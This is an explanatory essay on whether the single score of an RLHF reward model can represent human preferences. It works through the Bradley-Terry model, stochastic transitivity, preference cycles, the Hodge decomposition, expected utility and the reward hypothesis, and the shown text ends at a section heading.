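# Whether a single scalar score can represent human preferences over open-ended responses

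## What does the single score in a reward model stand for?

Reward models are a standard tool for training language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. A reward model takes a prompt and a complete response and outputs a single number, the score. To train the reward model, developers ask people called raters to pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, then fit the model's scores to these picks. The developers then train the language model to write responses that score highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

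Reducing each response to one number is a drastic simplification. One person may prefer a piece of advice for its accuracy, tone, or length, while another person may prefer different advice. Researchers disagree about how much harm the simplification does. Some of that disagreement is about wording, because a score can "represent" preferences in several senses, and the preferences can belong to one person or to millions.

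### The pipeline

The best-known early description of training with a reward model is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. The team trained a reward model on every pair of responses in each ranking, so a ranking of nine supplied 36 pairs. Finally, the language model wrote responses to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. A penalty kept the language model from drifting too far from its starting point, because a reward model is only accurate on the kind of text it was trained on.

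*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one part of "post-training", alongside imitation of good answers and a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer. In mathematics, the program compares the final result with a known solution and gives a score of 1 or 0, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

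Open-ended requests have no answer key. In the lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two different models, one in neat couplets and one looser. No program can look up which is better. According to *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026), such tasks are hard because success is ambiguous and has several dimensions, many different answers can be valid, and a response can satisfy one part of a request while failing another. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) puts open-ended generation at 56.4% of real use, citing Chatterji and colleagues (2025).

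For these requests, developers still rely on learned scores. The training recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses an off-the-shelf reward model for open-ended quality. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured what the learned score adds by training the same small model on 5,000 prompts in several ways. Training on mathematics with a checker and training on chat prompts with a reward model gave almost the same result on a mathematics test (79.8% and 79.2%). On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended conversation, the checker-trained model won 29.9% of its comparisons, while the model trained with the reward model won 61.2%. Another language model judged these comparisons, so the result is only indirect evidence about people's preferences. Still, the reward model was plainly rewarding something that the checker did not measure.

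Newer methods use rubrics, which are checklists of criteria, and have a language model judge each criterion separately. Even these usually end in one number: as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the approach, the trainer combines the separate judgments into a scalar reward. (A scalar is just a single number.)

### The formula that links scores to choices

Almost every reward model of this kind rests on the Bradley-Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo in 1929, who wanted the "playing strengths" of competitors in a tournament, and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. Here the responses are the competitors. Write r(A) for the score of response A. Then the preference probability, the chance that a rater drawn at random prefers A to B, is

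P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, so the probability p of preferring A is 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. A difference of 2 gives about 0.88, and a difference of 0 gives 0.5. Equivalently, the assumption is that the log odds of preferring A, log(p/(1−p)), equal the difference between the scores.

To fit the scores, developers minimise a loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted the raters' picks:

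loss = −log P(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

In the example, the model's loss is 0.31 if a rater picks A and 1.31 if a rater picks B. Training on a choice of A widens the gap between the two scores in proportion to 0.27, the probability the model gave to B, while a choice of B narrows it in proportion to 0.73, the probability the model gave to A. If 73 of 100 raters pick A, these changes cancel out and the gap stays at 1, which is how either-or choices can produce a graded score.

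That balancing assumes many verdicts on the same pair, which real datasets rarely have. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) contrast two uses of the formula in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. A public leaderboard used more than 1.7 million comparisons to rank 130 chatbots, an average of over 26,000 per chatbot. In a reward model's training data, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so the model can only estimate a 73–27 split by generalising from similar responses.

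Only differences between scores enter the formula, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as scores of 2 and 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a score on its own therefore has no meaning as a probability. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point, and shifted the scores so that the human-written answers averaged 0. The shift can even differ between prompts. If raters only compare responses to the same prompt, adding 5 to the score of every response on one prompt and nothing on the next leaves every prediction the same. A score of 3 for a poem and 1 for tax advice therefore doesn't show that the poem is better.

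In 2023 a method appeared that does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, or DPO, started from the penalised training goal described above. Its ideal solution has a known form: the trained model's probability of writing a response equals the starting model's probability times e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Here β is the strength of the penalty. Solving for the score gives

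score = β × log(new probability / old probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels. Developers can put what remains into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the language model directly on the raters' picks. If β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the implicit scores differ by 0.1 × log 4, about 0.14, which corresponds to a preference probability of 0.53. For the preference probability to reach 0.73, the ratio of A's probability to B's would have to grow about 22,000-fold, though this growth is spread over every word of two long texts.

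DPO removes the separate reward model but still turns judgments about pairs into a value for each response alone, as the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out. Any problem with using a single score therefore also applies to DPO's implicit score.

### Order, probability and value

A developer who says that the scores represent what people prefer could be making a claim about order, probabilities or value, and each claim needs different evidence.

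The weakest claim about the score is that it ranks responses, with better responses scoring higher. This is ordinal information. Cardinal information also includes how much better one response is than another. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to get the order right, because any transformation that keeps the order leaves the best response on top. They are right about one common use. If a system writes sixteen responses and shows the user the one with the highest score, the size of the gaps between scores doesn't affect which response the user sees.

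Reinforcement learning depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order, because it raises the *average* score. If three responses score 0, 1 and 3, a language model that always writes the middle one averages 1, and a model that picks the worst or the best with equal probability averages 1.5, so training favours the second model. If the scores are 0, 2 and 3 instead, the order is the same, but training favours the first model, which now averages 2. The penalised goal is just as sensitive to the gaps, since they determine how far each response's probability moves.

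Calibration requires more than ranking responses correctly. If a reward model's scores imply a 0.73 probability that one response is preferred to another, about 73 in 100 raters should prefer it. Calibrated probabilities distinguish a near-consensus from a contested question, which a ranking alone cannot do. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on a benchmark with four responses per prompt. They converted the scores into a probability that each response was the best and compared these probabilities with the benchmark's answers. Models that chose well also tended to be well calibrated, but not always. This relationship was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following exact instructions. However, a benchmark with a designated best response measures agreement with its answer key, not the share of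 people who would prefer each response.

The score could also stand for value. Scores that measure value can be averaged over prompts and traded off, so a gain of 5 in one place outweighs four losses of 1 elsewhere. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example of why Bradley-Terry scores may not measure value. One improved response fixes an obvious spelling error, and another replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Nearly everyone prefers the improved version in both cases, so the gap in scores is about the same. The gap reflects what share of people prefer the improved response, which can be large even when the improvement is trivial.

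This becomes a problem when a developer has to choose between whole models. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, model A avoids a critical medical error on one prompt, which is worth 100, and model B is slightly nicer on two other prompts, worth 0.2 each. B wins on more prompts, two to one, but A has a much higher total value. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no procedure that uses only verdicts about which response is better can always find the most preferred model, because the same verdicts are compatible with different preferences that favor different models.

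Developers usually ask raters to compare responses rather than score them, partly because people seem to be worse at scoring. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports experiments in which 100 people per task either compared items or scored them. Scoring typically took longer, often much longer, and orderings derived from the scores were not reliably better than those derived from comparisons. People apparently don't compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. Raters often also mark *how much* better a response is, but Lambert reports that developers most commonly reduce this to "chosen" and "rejected". Meta used the extra information in training Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 after the gains shrank.

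Whitfill and Slocum instead asked raters how much they would pay for the improvement. Five raters answered for over 25,000 pairs and said the question made each judgment roughly 6 to 10% slower. A model trained on the dollar amounts predicted held-out dollar amounts with 56% less error than one trained on plain verdicts. A model that has seen dollar amounts should be better at predicting them, and the raters didn't spend real money, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. But it does show that their answers were more than noise.

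### Whose preference?

A preference probability of 0.73 can describe one person or many. One person who is torn between A and B might pick A 73 times out of 100 if the same moment could be repeated. Another might prefer the brisk answer, A, at work and the gentle one, B, late at night, and be at work 73% of the time. In a population, 73% of people might firmly prefer A while the other 27% just as firmly prefer B. All three cases give the same score gap of 1 between A and B.

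Sun and colleagues describe the usual reading, in which the score represents a population of raters. Each response has a true value, each rater perceives it with a personal bias, and the randomness comes from drawing a rater. They add that the same formula follows if the randomness lies in the comparison itself. With one verdict per pair, the data do not show which source of randomness is present.

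InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which gives some idea of how much disagreement a single score has to represent. If every pair were equally contested, that rate would mean a split of about 84 to 16 on each pair. The figure doesn't separate carelessness from real differences in taste. Reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other raters. The drop is small, but all of these raters had been hired for the same project. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method aligns a model with a specific group, mostly their raters and researchers, rather than with any broader notion of human values.

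Whether a single score can represent preferences therefore depends on whose preferences they are and what range of situations the score covers. For one person at one moment, scores can easily preserve the order of five poems, provided the person's preferences aren't circular. For one person across situations, the score has to average over circumstances the prompt doesn't mention, and Lambert notes that preferences drift and shift with framing even while raters are at work. For a population, the score has to balance the preferences of people who want different things, and majority preferences can be circular even when each person's ranking is consistent. Measuring how much better one response is than another also gets harder. One person can perhaps judge that the medical fix matters 500 times more than the nicer wording, but comparing one person's 500 with another's requires a unit that both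 share.

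## When does a score that fits the preferences exist?

Suppose one reader compares every pair among five poems, each time naming the better poem or calling it a tie. Under mild conditions, five scores can reproduce the reader's ordering of the poems. If many raters compare the poems, the scores may also have to match the share of raters who prefer one poem to the other in each pair. That requires much stricter conditions, which real preferences will almost never meet exactly. So for reward models, it also matters how far preferences are from meeting those conditions, and which scores training produces when none fit exactly.

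### Scores that match an order

*Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) treats a person's preferences as answers to a questionnaire about every pair of options. The answers are complete if the person answers every question, either by picking an option or by calling the two equally good. They are transitive if a person who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. For a finite set of options, scores that match the answers exist exactly when the answers are complete and transitive.

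Preferences that follow a score must share two properties of numbers. Given any two responses, either one is preferred or they tie, and if A is preferred to B and B to C, then A is preferred to C.

For the other half, Osborne and Rubinstein start by removing the worst of the five poems (or all of the worst, if several tie) and giving it a score of 1. They then remove the worst of the remaining poems and give it a 2, and so on until none are left. Completeness and transitivity guarantee that there is always a worst poem to remove. If the reader prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the procedure fails when only those three are left, because each is preferred to one of the others and so none is the worst.

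Scores built this way are only ordinal, so they rank responses but the size of the gap between two scores has no meaning. Making the gaps meaningful requires further conditions, such as those of expected utility theory, which starts from preferences between gambles.

On infinite sets, complete and transitive preferences can still have no score. The classic example, which Osborne and Rubinstein credit to Gérard Debreu in 1954, is a lexicographic preference, one that works like the order of words in a dictionary. Imagine options that vary in safety and in eloquence, where each can be any real number from 0 to 1. A person always prefers the safer option and looks at eloquence only to break exact ties. These preferences are complete and transitive, but no score can match them:

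1. At each level of safety, the most eloquent option must score higher than the least eloquent one, so each level takes up an interval of scores.
2. Intervals for different levels can't overlap, because every option at a higher level of safety beats every option at a lower level.
3. Every interval contains a fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers), so each level of safety would have a fraction of its own.
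4. There are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, as Georg Cantor proved, so this is impossible.

A response is a finite string of characters, so all possible responses could in principle be put in one numbered list, and any complete and transitive preference over such a list can be represented by a score. Debreu's example therefore doesn't rule out a score for reward models to learn. A score can even represent strict priorities. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a cinema with 40 rows and 50 columns and a visitor who wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far left as possible. The score 50 × row − column + 1 puts all 2,000 seats in the right order. Similarly, with 40 grades of safety and 50 of eloquence, 50 × safety + eloquence always puts safety first, because one more grade of safety adds 50 points and eloquence can make up at most 49. With finer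 grades of eloquence, safety would need a larger weight.

For order alone, then, the obstacles are cycles and pairs that a person can't compare at all.

### Scores that match probabilities

A reward model also has to match preference probabilities, and here the conditions come in several strengths. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, set out three grades of "stochastic transitivity", the version of transitivity that applies to probabilities. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C. Each condition limits the share who can prefer A to C:

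| Condition | Share who prefer A to C | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least half | at least 50% |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | at least the smaller of the two shares | at least 70% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least the larger of the two shares | at least 80% |
| Bradley-Terry model | one exact value | 90.3% |

The three forms of stochastic transitivity apply whenever at least half of raters prefer response A to B and at least half prefer B to C. The weak form is the ordinal condition applied to majorities. Okahara and colleagues point out that it holds exactly when "at least half of raters prefer this one" sorts all the responses into a single ranking, possibly with ties.

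Strong stochastic transitivity follows from using score differences. If A scores at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then the gap between A and C is at least as wide as the gap between A and B or between B and C. The preference for A over C must therefore be at least as strong as either of the other two. Fang and colleagues note that this holds for a family of models, not only Bradley-Terry. Louis Thurstone's 1927 model, for example, uses the normal curve to turn score gaps into probabilities. Thurstone's model would put the last figure in the table at 91.4% instead of 90.3%, but it can't go below 80% either.

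Preferences can easily satisfy the weak condition and fail the strong one. Suppose A is a poem, B is the same poem with a spelling error, and C is a poem in a very different style. 99% of raters prefer A to B, while 60% prefer A to C, as a matter of taste. The spelling error matters little next to the difference in style, so 58% still prefer B to C. The majorities rank the poems A, B, C, and a score can match that order. No score can match the percentages, because strong stochastic transitivity would require at least 99% to prefer A to C. Bradley-Terry scores that fit the two comparisons with A would imply that only 1.5% of raters prefer B to C. The mismatch arises because a trivial difference can produce a near-unanimous preference, as in Whitfill and Slocum's spelling example, and not because any of these raters is confused or inconsistent.

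### The cycle condition

The exact condition for Bradley-Terry scores is short. Write L(A,B) for the log odds of preferring A to B, so that L(B,A) = −L(A,B). Scores that reproduce every preference probability exist if and only if

L(A,B) + L(B,C) + L(C,A) = 0

and the same holds for every longer cycle of compared responses. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives a proof that needs only a few lines. If the scores exist, the sum is (r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)), and everything cancels. Now suppose instead that all the cycle sums are zero. Give A a score of 0 and give every other response its log odds against A. Because the sum around A, B and C is zero, L(B,C) equals L(B,A) − L(C,A), which is the score of B minus the score of C. If raters never compared some response with A directly, add up the log odds along any chain of comparisons that leads to A. Every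 chain gives the same total, because two chains with different totals would form a cycle with a nonzero sum.

*Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) compares the condition to currency trading. If a pound buys 1.20 euros and a euro buys 1.10 dollars, a pound should buy 1.32 dollars. At any other rate, a trader could make money by trading round the loop in one direction. A single list of prices can account for all the exchange rates exactly when no such loop is profitable. Odds must multiply in the same way. In the table's example, the odds of preferring A to B are 7 to 3 and the odds of preferring B to C are 4 to 1, so the odds of preferring A to C must be 28 to 3, or 90.3%.

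The condition assumes that no comparison is unanimous. If every rater prefers A to B, the log odds are infinite and no finite scores fit, even if the preferences are consistent. Training would keep widening the gap between the two scores until something else stopped it.

Fang and colleagues assess how demanding the condition is by counting the free preference probabilities and the free scores. Among n responses there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, each with a preference probability that could in principle take any value. There are only n−1 free scores, since adding a constant to all of them changes nothing. Three responses give 3 probabilities and 2 free scores, ten give 45 and 9, and a hundred give 4,950 and 99. To fit ten responses exactly, the probabilities must satisfy 36 independent constraints. We should not expect that of real preferences, so an imperfect fit is by itself only a weak objection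 to the model. Having few scores also makes the model useful, because it allows predictions about pairs that no rater has compared.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that Bradley-Terry scores always exist if, for a given prompt, one process supplies the chosen responses and another independently supplies the rejected ones. Suppose a strong model writes response A 40% of the time and response B 20% of the time, while a weak model writes A 10% of the time and B 20%. If the developer always labels the strong model's response as chosen, a pair has A chosen over B with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 and B chosen over A with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. A therefore wins 80% of the pairs that contain both, which fits scores of log 4 for A and 0 for B. Pukdee and colleagues also prove a converse, that whenever Bradley-Terry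 scores exist, some pair of independent processes would produce the same preference probabilities.

When developers build comparison data by pairing responses from a good source with responses from a bad one, the way the data is built guarantees that a single score will fit it. That score measures how much more typical a response is of the good source than of the bad one. No one's preferences went into the labels, so the close fit is no evidence that human preferences have the same structure.

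### A cycle at two to one

The simplest complete failure is a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. The log odds are log 2, or about 0.69, for each comparison, so they sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, instead of zero.

The best Bradley-Terry scores for this cycle are all equal, because the three responses play identical roles and the fit has only one solution. Equal scores predict an even split on every pair, which gives a loss of exactly 1 bit per comparison with base-2 logarithms. A model that predicted the true probability of 2/3 would have an average loss of 0.918 bits, so using a single score adds about 0.08 bits per comparison.

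That loss is all the information the preferences contained. Someone who knew the true probabilities could guess two verdicts in three correctly, while someone who had only the scores would do no better than chance. The loss is small because a 2/3 preference is a weak signal. If each preference in the cycle held with probability 0.9, the scores would still be equal, but the loss would rise to 0.53 bits.

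A developer could still rank the responses by scoring A at 1.39, B at 0.69 and C at 0. These scores reproduce two of the three probabilities exactly, but they predict that 80% of raters prefer A to C when only 33% do. The excess loss triples, to about 0.25 bits. The ranking would correctly predict 56% of individual verdicts, against 50% for equal scores, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would choose it, even though the usual training loss favours equal scores.

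Tied scores are also misleading, because they normally suggest that raters don't care which response they get. Here, raters prefer one response by two to one in every pair, but the scores are the same as they would be if raters were indifferent.

### Separating the part that scores can express

Most preferences combine a good deal of order with some circularity. Jiang and colleagues showed how to separate the two using the Hodge decomposition, which they adapted from geometry and topology. They treat responses as points and each compared pair as a line that carries a flow, which can be the log odds. Any set of flows splits in exactly one way into a score part, where each flow is the difference between two scores, and a cyclic part, where each response's gains against some responses cancel its losses against others. Ordinary least squares finds the scores whose differences come closest to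 the log odds, and the remainder is the cyclic part.

In an example from Xing, responses A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and every rater would agree on that order after careful thought. But raters have limited attention, and B's advantage over C is obvious while A's advantages over both are subtle. In one version of the example, 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. When every pair is equally common in the data, the least-squares score of a response is its average log odds against all three responses, counting zero for itself. That gives 0.27 for A, 0.53 for B and −0.80 for C.

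| Preference | Share of raters | Log odds | Score part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 0.40 | −0.27 | 0.67 |
| B over C | 88% | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| C over A | 40% | −0.40 | −1.07 | 0.67 |

The cyclic part is the same size for every pair, but the majorities contain no cycle, since A beats B and C, and B beats C. A cyclic part only means that the percentages don't add up the way score differences must. Here it comes entirely from uneven attention.

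Jiang and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the cyclic part alongside any ranking to show how far the ranking can be trusted. In votes on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, Xing found a cyclic share of 4.2%, where chance alone would produce about 2.5%. Xing also calculates that, when preferences are not too lopsided, the best possible scores lose information equal to about one eighth of the average squared cyclic part per comparison, measured with natural logarithms. In the two-to-one cycle, the log odds are entirely cyclic, so the rule gives 0.69² / 8 = 0.060, or 0.087 bits, close to the exact value of 0.082 bits.

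How well a score works depends on where the cycles in the preferences occur, as well as on how large the cyclic part is. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets who disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and about how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. A score could reliably separate the two groups but not rank the foods within either. If preferences over responses are cyclic in the same way, a reward model could still steer a language model away from bad responses, even though its ranking of the good ones would mean little.

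If raters have compared every pair, checking all the triangles is enough, because if every triangle sums to zero, every longer cycle does too. This isn't guaranteed when some pairs are missing. Jiang and colleagues show a comparison graph in which every triangle is consistent but six items still form a preference cycle.

### What training finds when no exact score exists

Developers fit the Bradley-Terry model whether or not the cycle condition holds, and the fit produces definite scores either way. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, training picks the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones. Closeness here means the average extra loss per comparison (0.08 bits for the cycle), so pairs that appear more often in the data count for more. Mathematicians call this a projection because it replaces the preferences with the nearest set that scores can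 express. If exact scores exist, training finds them, at least for the kinds of pairs that appear in the data.

If no scores fit the preferences, the closest-fitting scores can rank responses in the wrong order even when the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, where the three pairs are equally common, the fitted scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The reward model ranks B above A, although A is truly better, and predicts that 47% of raters prefer A when 60% do.

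The reversal happens because the best fit makes each response's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and 88% of its comparisons with C, an average of 64%. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, so it averages only 60%. B therefore gets the higher score, because its large margin over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. More raters wouldn't help, since unlimited data would produce the same scores. The reversal is also hard to detect from the loss, because the misfit adds only about 0.06 bits per comparison, less than in the two-to-one cycle.

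The fitted order also depends on how often the developer had raters compare each pair. Suppose the percentages stayed the same as before, but raters judged A against B more often than the other two pairs. The fit would put more weight on that pair, and A would come out on top once it was judged about 1.4 times as often as each of the others. So two developers could ask the same people about the same three responses and train reward models that rank different responses first. When exact scores exist, this can't happen with enough data, because the same scores fit every pair.

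The least-squares scores from the Hodge decomposition also reverse A and B, but by a gap of 0.27 instead of 0.12. The two methods agree closely only when preferences are near an even split. Okahara and colleagues warn that for binary verdicts, no experimental design guarantees that a Bradley-Terry fit will recover the score part cleanly, because the fit matches probabilities and the decomposition works on log odds.

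Pukdee and colleagues find that, with limited data, how quickly a model learns the scores also depends on the margin (how lopsided the preferences are) and connectivity (how well the compared pairs link the responses together).

Poor connectivity also makes the cycle condition hard to check. In typical reward-model data, each response appears in only one comparison, so there are no cycles to test. Any set of percentages would then pass, and we could detect a misfit only indirectly, from how the model generalises between similar responses. Rankings like those InstructGPT's raters produced cover every pair in a group, but a rater who puts nine responses in order can't report a cycle, even if they would have produced one when judging the 36 pairs separately.

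Passing the test would not prove that the scores measure quality. Xing shows that some biases fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Suppose raters' preference for a familiar format consistently adds 1.5 points to a response's score. A response with a true value of 2 in an unfamiliar format then scores 2, while one with a true value of 1 in the familiar format scores 2.5. All the cycle sums are zero and the predictions are exact, even though the worse response scores higher.

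## What speaks for using a single score?

Real preferences almost never meet the cycle condition exactly, yet developers keep training reward models that give each response one score, usually because scores take little compute and need relatively little data. An older and more ambitious argument is that anyone with coherent preferences already has a score, whether or not they could state it.

### Coherent preferences

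The argument goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 studied preferences between lotteries. A lottery here is any set of outcomes with a probability for each. A language model is a lottery too, because it can answer the same prompt in many ways, some more likely than others. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, list four conditions on a person's preferences between lotteries. Two are completeness and transitivity, the conditions for an ordinal score, which now have to hold for lotteries too. The other two concern mixtures of lotteries A, B and C:

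- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, never changes which of them the person prefers.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if each outcome can be given a number, its utility, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how to measure these utilities, using three holiday destinations as an example. Suppose someone likes Cardiff most and Amsterdam least, and Cardiff's utility is set at 1 and Amsterdam's at 0. If this person is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam,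 Bangkok's utility is 0.75.

Reinforcement learning needs this kind of score because it maximises an average. But the theorem proves that a coherent person has such utilities, not that a reward model learns them. Raters don't choose between lotteries over responses, so the reward model infers the gaps between scores from how often raters pick one response over another. Fixing a spelling error can therefore raise the score as much as fixing dangerous medical advice, if raters prefer the corrected version equally often.

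The best-known argument that people *ought* to meet the conditions is the money pump, a series of trades that takes money from someone with circular preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives an example set in a dean's office in 1955. A job candidate holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers C to A because it pays much more, B to C because it carries more prestige for slightly less money, and A to B for the same reason. The dean charges $20 for each swap, first from A to C, then from C to B, and then from B to A. The candidate now has the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the swaps.

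A candidate who knows the dean's plan can avoid this by reasoning backwards. Accepting the second swap would lead to the third, which would leave the candidate with A and less money. The candidate prefers C to that outcome, so they stop after the first swap, having paid $20 for something they wanted.

Gustafsson answers with a money pump that works on people who think ahead. In the dean's office, the dean would first offer to end the meeting at once for $20, leaving the candidate with A. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer to swap A for B for free, and if the candidate refuses that too, to swap A for C for free. The candidate expects to accept the last offer, because they prefer C to A. They would therefore take B at the second offer, because they prefer B to C. Since refusing to pay at the start would leave them with B, the candidate pays $20 to keep A, even though they could have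 kept it for free by refusing all three offers.

Rabinowicz, who once thought foresight was enough protection, describes another such pump in *Money Pump with Foresight* but still doubts that being exploitable proves a person irrational. A candidate could also resolve at the outset to refuse every offer, and then do so. Gustafsson objects that the candidate would be acting against their own preference for C over A at the last offer. That isn't very convincing, since people often keep resolutions they would rather drop. Others say that adopting the plan changes the candidate's preferences, and Gustafsson has a better reply to them. If the candidate has to give up circular preferences to escape the pump, the escape supports the case against having such preferences.

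Even a perfect money pump would show only how people should choose, not how they do choose. Another of Gustafsson's examples shows how easily a cycle could arise. Someone can't taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar in coffee, or between two and three, so they prefer the smaller amount each time. But they can taste the difference between one and three, and they prefer three. Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence that people are irrational by separating people's goals from their behaviour in pursuing them. This distinction helps little with training a reward model, which learns only from the behaviour.

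The money pump also requires a single agent who trades, and a pool of raters who each judged a few pairs is not a single agent. But a developer might be. A developer who released a new model whenever most raters preferred it to the current one could go round a cycle and pay for training each time. That's a practical reason to impose a consistent order, but it doesn't determine which order. In the two-to-one cycle, the raters' verdicts give no reason to rank A first rather than B or C.

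### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is a version of this claim from reinforcement learning. It states that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received step by step. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes the related proposal that maximising reward in a rich environment could produce perception, language, social skill and the other abilities associated with intelligence. Its main example is AlphaZero, a program that discovered new opening sequences in Go on its own, with a reward of only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The paper adds that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and can come from human feedback.

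Silver and colleagues also argue that the choice of reward may not matter much. A squirrel that maximised survival time and one that minimised pain would both need to see, climb and remember where the nuts are. This is encouraging for someone who wants to build a capable system, but getting a system to do what people prefer depends on choosing the right reward. Silver and colleagues' hypothesis could therefore be entirely true even if a reward model's scores misrepresented its raters' preferences.

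Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that intelligent agents have to balance conflicting objectives, which a single reward does badly. They accept that one reward may suffice for learning, imitation and basic language, but point out that a weighted sum can never select some reasonable compromises. Suppose three responses are graded (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for accuracy and warmth. With any weights that add up to 1, the balanced response scores 4 and at least one of the other two scores 5 or more.

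This is a problem with weighted sums, not with single scores. If the score is the lower of the two grades, the balanced response scores 4 and ranks first, while the others score 0. Vamplew and colleagues also mention strict priorities, but a single score can represent those unless the options are infinitely fine-grained, as in Debreu's example. Their point about changing goals is harder to answer. An agent that receives the grades separately can learn about each and adapt quickly when priorities shift, whereas an agent that receives only the total can't recover the grades from it.

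Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when the reward hypothesis holds. They start from preferences between lotteries over histories, where a history is everything an agent has observed and done. If the reward for a step can depend on the entire history, the four conditions are enough, because the reward can be the change in utility from that step. If the reward can depend only on the latest step, the preferences must also meet a fifth condition, which is that adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in their utilities by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step.

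The fifth condition rules out a preference for consistent spelling, for example. Suppose a reader is happy with "colour" and "grey" or with "color" and "gray", but dislikes a mixture. If each word has its own reward, the two consistent texts have the same combined total as the two mixed ones, because each pair of texts contains the same four words. The consistent texts therefore can't both score higher than both mixed texts. Abel, Dabney and colleagues had already proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that no step-by-step reward can express certain tasks.

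A reward model avoids this difficulty because it reads the whole response before scoring it. For single responses, the result of Bowling and colleagues therefore requires only the original four conditions, and it provides no evidence that people's preferences meet them. The fifth condition would matter if a developer scored each reply in a conversation without showing the reward model the earlier ones, then added up the scores. Completeness is also a substantial assumption. As *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to reject goals that are incomparable or have no common measure.

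Developers may want to violate the independence condition. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful model that gives harmful responses at most 1% of the time. Model A averages 5 for helpfulness and is never harmful, while model B averages 8 and is harmful 2% of the time. The developer prefers A because B exceeds the limit. But a system that sends half its prompts to each model averages 6.5 and is harmful 1% of the time, so the developer prefers it to either model.

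No single score can match these preferences, because the average score of a half-and-half mixture lies halfway between the scores of its ingredients. For example, subtracting 1.5 points for each percentage point of harm gives A, B and the mixture 5 points each, and no score can do better than this tie. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with such limits can violate both independence and continuity. They treat these goals as outside the hypothesis, which is consistent, but a developer with a safety limit still has to enforce it some other way.

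### Having to choose

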